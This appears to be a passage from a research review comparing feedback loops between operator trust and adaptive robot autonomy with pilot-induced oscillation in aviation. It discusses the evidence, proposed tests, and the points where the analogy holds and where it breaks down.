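No published experiment appears to have recorded a sustained swing between trust and autonomy. The nearest observation is "conflict for control", in which an operator and a robot's software repeatedly override each other's choice of who should drive. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robot*, encountered it with a physical robot and named it one of two major challenges for robots that share the right to switch control. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes software that considers the operator's state and intent and ranks reasons for switching by how critical they are, but does not rely on a trust estimate. The conflicts that Chiou and colleagues encountered are good evidence that an operator and a robot can get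 caught in a cycle of switching control, but not that trust can cause one.

### Which aviation lessons hold

The lesson that transfers best is to evaluate the person and the automation together, because it holds whether the feedback is positive or negative. Varga's point that people change once automation is introduced applies directly to adaptive robots whose designers measured trust while the level of autonomy was fixed.

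Prinzel's experiment suggests how to test an operator and robot together. Researchers could record how a robot's autonomy changed with one operator and replay the same changes to another, which would show whether the coupling itself helps or harms. They could also freeze the robot's autonomy partway through a session. If a swing in trust then dies away, the loop was probably sustaining it, just as an oscillation is pilot-induced if it stops when the pilot lets go of the controls.

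Limiting how strongly the robot responds, in proportion to the delay, is sound only where extra autonomy reduces trust. In those cases, the designer needs to estimate the total delay. The National Research Council committee found that some aircraft had problems because engineers had divided the allowable delay badly among subsystems, or had not divided it at all. The designer of a trust loop would similarly need to divide the allowable delay among the averaging of evidence, the interval between updates, and the time before a busy operator notices what the robot is doing.

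The designer can choose the robot's share of *k* but not the operator's. Williams and colleagues suggest that their models for the whole population and for three groups of supervisors can predict the trust of someone new to the robot. But good performance slightly lowered the modeled trust of the pessimistic group, so a response limit chosen for the average person could have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

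A cautious response is also slow. Suppose a failure suddenly lowers the autonomy that the operator will accept. With a 60-second delay, the strongest response that doesn't overshoot has a *k* of 0.37 per minute, and it still leaves about a third of the excess autonomy after three minutes. An operator's takeover should therefore take effect at once, without passing through the trust estimate.

Designers could instead cap how fast autonomy can change, but a cap adds lag in large swings, as a slow control surface does, so it isn't equivalent to a smaller *k*. By the earlier formulas for rate limiting, a cap would not by itself start a lasting oscillation as long as *k*·τ stayed below about 1.2. Using a cap in place of a modest *k* therefore adds lag without the stability margin that a modest *k* provides.

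Announcing mode changes is at least as important for robots as for aircraft. A pilot usually feels within seconds that an aircraft has changed, but in Li and Zhang's game autonomy is a probability of refusing an order. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the robot will still obey the next order half the time, and when it does, the operator will see nothing unusual. The National Research Council committee also advises designers to make the system behave as consistently as possible, so that the pilot doesn't adapt in the wrong way. That is a reason not to adjust autonomy often, even if each change is announced, and a busy operator may stop listening to a robot that reports every small change.

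Testing under urgency carries over in principle, though it will be harder to do. Like pilots in ground simulators, the people in most of the robot experiments described earlier had little reason to feel urgency, because nobody could get hurt. Aviation tests provoke an oscillation within seconds, but a trust loop with a one-minute delay takes about 12 minutes to complete three swings, and the operator has to be under pressure throughout. A useful test might give the operator a demanding second task, make the robot fail at an awkward moment and then keep the session going. The committee wanted test pilots to look for problems actively, and engineers to assume that an aircraft was susceptible until they had shown otherwise. Robot designers could easily adopt both practices.

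The evidence is mixed on whether slowing one of two adapting parties helps. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* recommends fast adaptation instead, which is possible because sensors measure an aircraft's response many times a second. A robot cannot finish adapting before its operator, because it has to infer trust from how the operator reacts. If the two need to adapt at different speeds, the robot has to be the slower one. But where extra autonomy increases trust, adapting slowly only delays the runaway feedback between them. A better protection in that case is a minimum level of autonomy, or an occasional low-risk task that lets a distrusted robot show what it can do.

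Letting go works for a pilot if the aircraft is stable by itself and has height to spare. Many ground robots can simply stop, but some teams need both the person and the automation to keep working. In Varga's simulated road maintenance vehicle, the person controls a mechanical arm while the automation steers, and the system becomes unstable if either is missing. In Li and Zhang's rescue game, neither side can safely withdraw because each has an ability the other lacks. For such teams, the equivalent of letting go is to freeze the division of control at a level both sides have practiced, which breaks the loop between trust and autonomy while everyone keeps working.

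### Where the comparison breaks down

Speed is the most obvious difference. The T-38's pilot had about a second before the oscillation became violent, while an operator in a four-minute swing has time to notice it, ask a colleague or turn off the adaptation. A slow loop can still be unstable, because the stability limit depends on *k*·τ, not on the delay alone, but it is much less likely to kill someone before they understand what is happening. This weakens the case for treating the two problems as equally dangerous.

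Slow swings are also harder to recognize. If trust and autonomy rise and fall over several days, an operator may blame the changes on the weather, the workload or a software update. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) recommends matching a trust model to the timescale on which conditions change. It adds that people working closely with a robot may rely on it more or less from moment to moment without changing their attitude toward it. If the robot treated each change in reliance as a change in trust, it would create a much faster loop than its designers intended, driven by reliance rather than trust.

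An aircraft's computers measure its attitude directly, but a robot has to infer trust, and some measures make that inference circular. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes a study that measured trust by how long a search robot spent at each level of autonomy. This is reasonable when the operator chooses the level. If the robot chooses, more autonomy counts as more trust, which leads to more autonomy, and the level can keep rising even if the operator's opinion never changes. Asking people directly doesn't always help either. In another study in the same survey, the automation's reliability affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on pilots' self-reported trust.

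High autonomy also reduces the evidence available for estimating trust. Glenn Wilson, in Hancock and colleagues' article, points out that operators who mainly monitor a system do very little that a computer can observe, and suggests using signals from the brain, heart and eyes instead. The trust estimate may therefore be worst when the robot has the most control. These are serious objections to the analogy with PIO, where both sides usually react to real motion. Trust-based robots look more like the X-15's adaptive system, which lowered its gain in response to electrical noise.

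Many robots have only a few levels of autonomy, which can make cycling more likely. Suppose a robot has two levels, one above what the operator accepts and one below. At the higher level, trust falls until the estimate of it drops below the robot's threshold. At the lower level, trust recovers until the estimate rises above the threshold again. The robot keeps alternating, however weakly it or the operator reacts, because trust stays steady at neither level. With a one-minute delay, each full cycle takes at least four minutes. Setting a higher threshold for regaining autonomy than for losing it slows the cycle but doesn't end it. Adding a level between the two might end it.

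A robot that has many autonomy levels but updates only once per task has a limit more like the pilot's on how strongly it can correct. If its trust estimate is one task out of date, swings grow when each update is sized to remove more than the whole excess.

Operators can also learn the robot's rule and use it to influence what the robot does. The crossover model describes a pilot who only reacts to errors, but an operator might deliberately interrupt a competent robot to keep it cautious, or tolerate a bad decision to keep its help. Pilots anticipate too, and in Rabiee and colleagues' experiment a preview of the path greatly improved people's tracking. Anticipation might stabilize a trust loop in the same way, since an operator who knows that the robot will become bolder again in a few minutes has less reason to react. Unlike a pilot, though, an operator may try to change how the robot assesses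 them. That operator is no longer supplying feedback in the sense that the model requires, and *k* is no longer fixed. Nobody seems to have measured how often operators do this.

The weakest part of the comparison is the evidence about trust. McRuer and Krendel listed nineteen sets of measurements behind a single rule for how pilots adapt, the crossover model. Tohidi (2020) could build on this rule in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, which presents a pilot model that reproduces it while adapting to uncertainty in the aircraft, and proves that the whole loop is stable. Trust research has found some regularities, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists three: trust carries over from one moment to the next, failures affect it more than successes, and an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same automation. The third is only partly reassuring, because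 a robot that keeps changing its autonomy is not quite the same automation each time it is used.

Most experiments could not have detected a swing in trust. *The dynamic nature of trust* (2023) argues that most studies of trust between people and robots measure it in a single session, which can't show growth or decline, and calls for studies that follow people over time. Engineers could adapt the method they used on pilots by varying a robot's autonomy in a pattern built from a few known frequencies, recording the operator's trust, and calculating the gain and lag at each frequency. This would show whether the feedback is positive or negative and how strong it is. It would be slow, since ten cycles of a four-minute swing take 40 minutes and ten cycles of a daily one take ten days.
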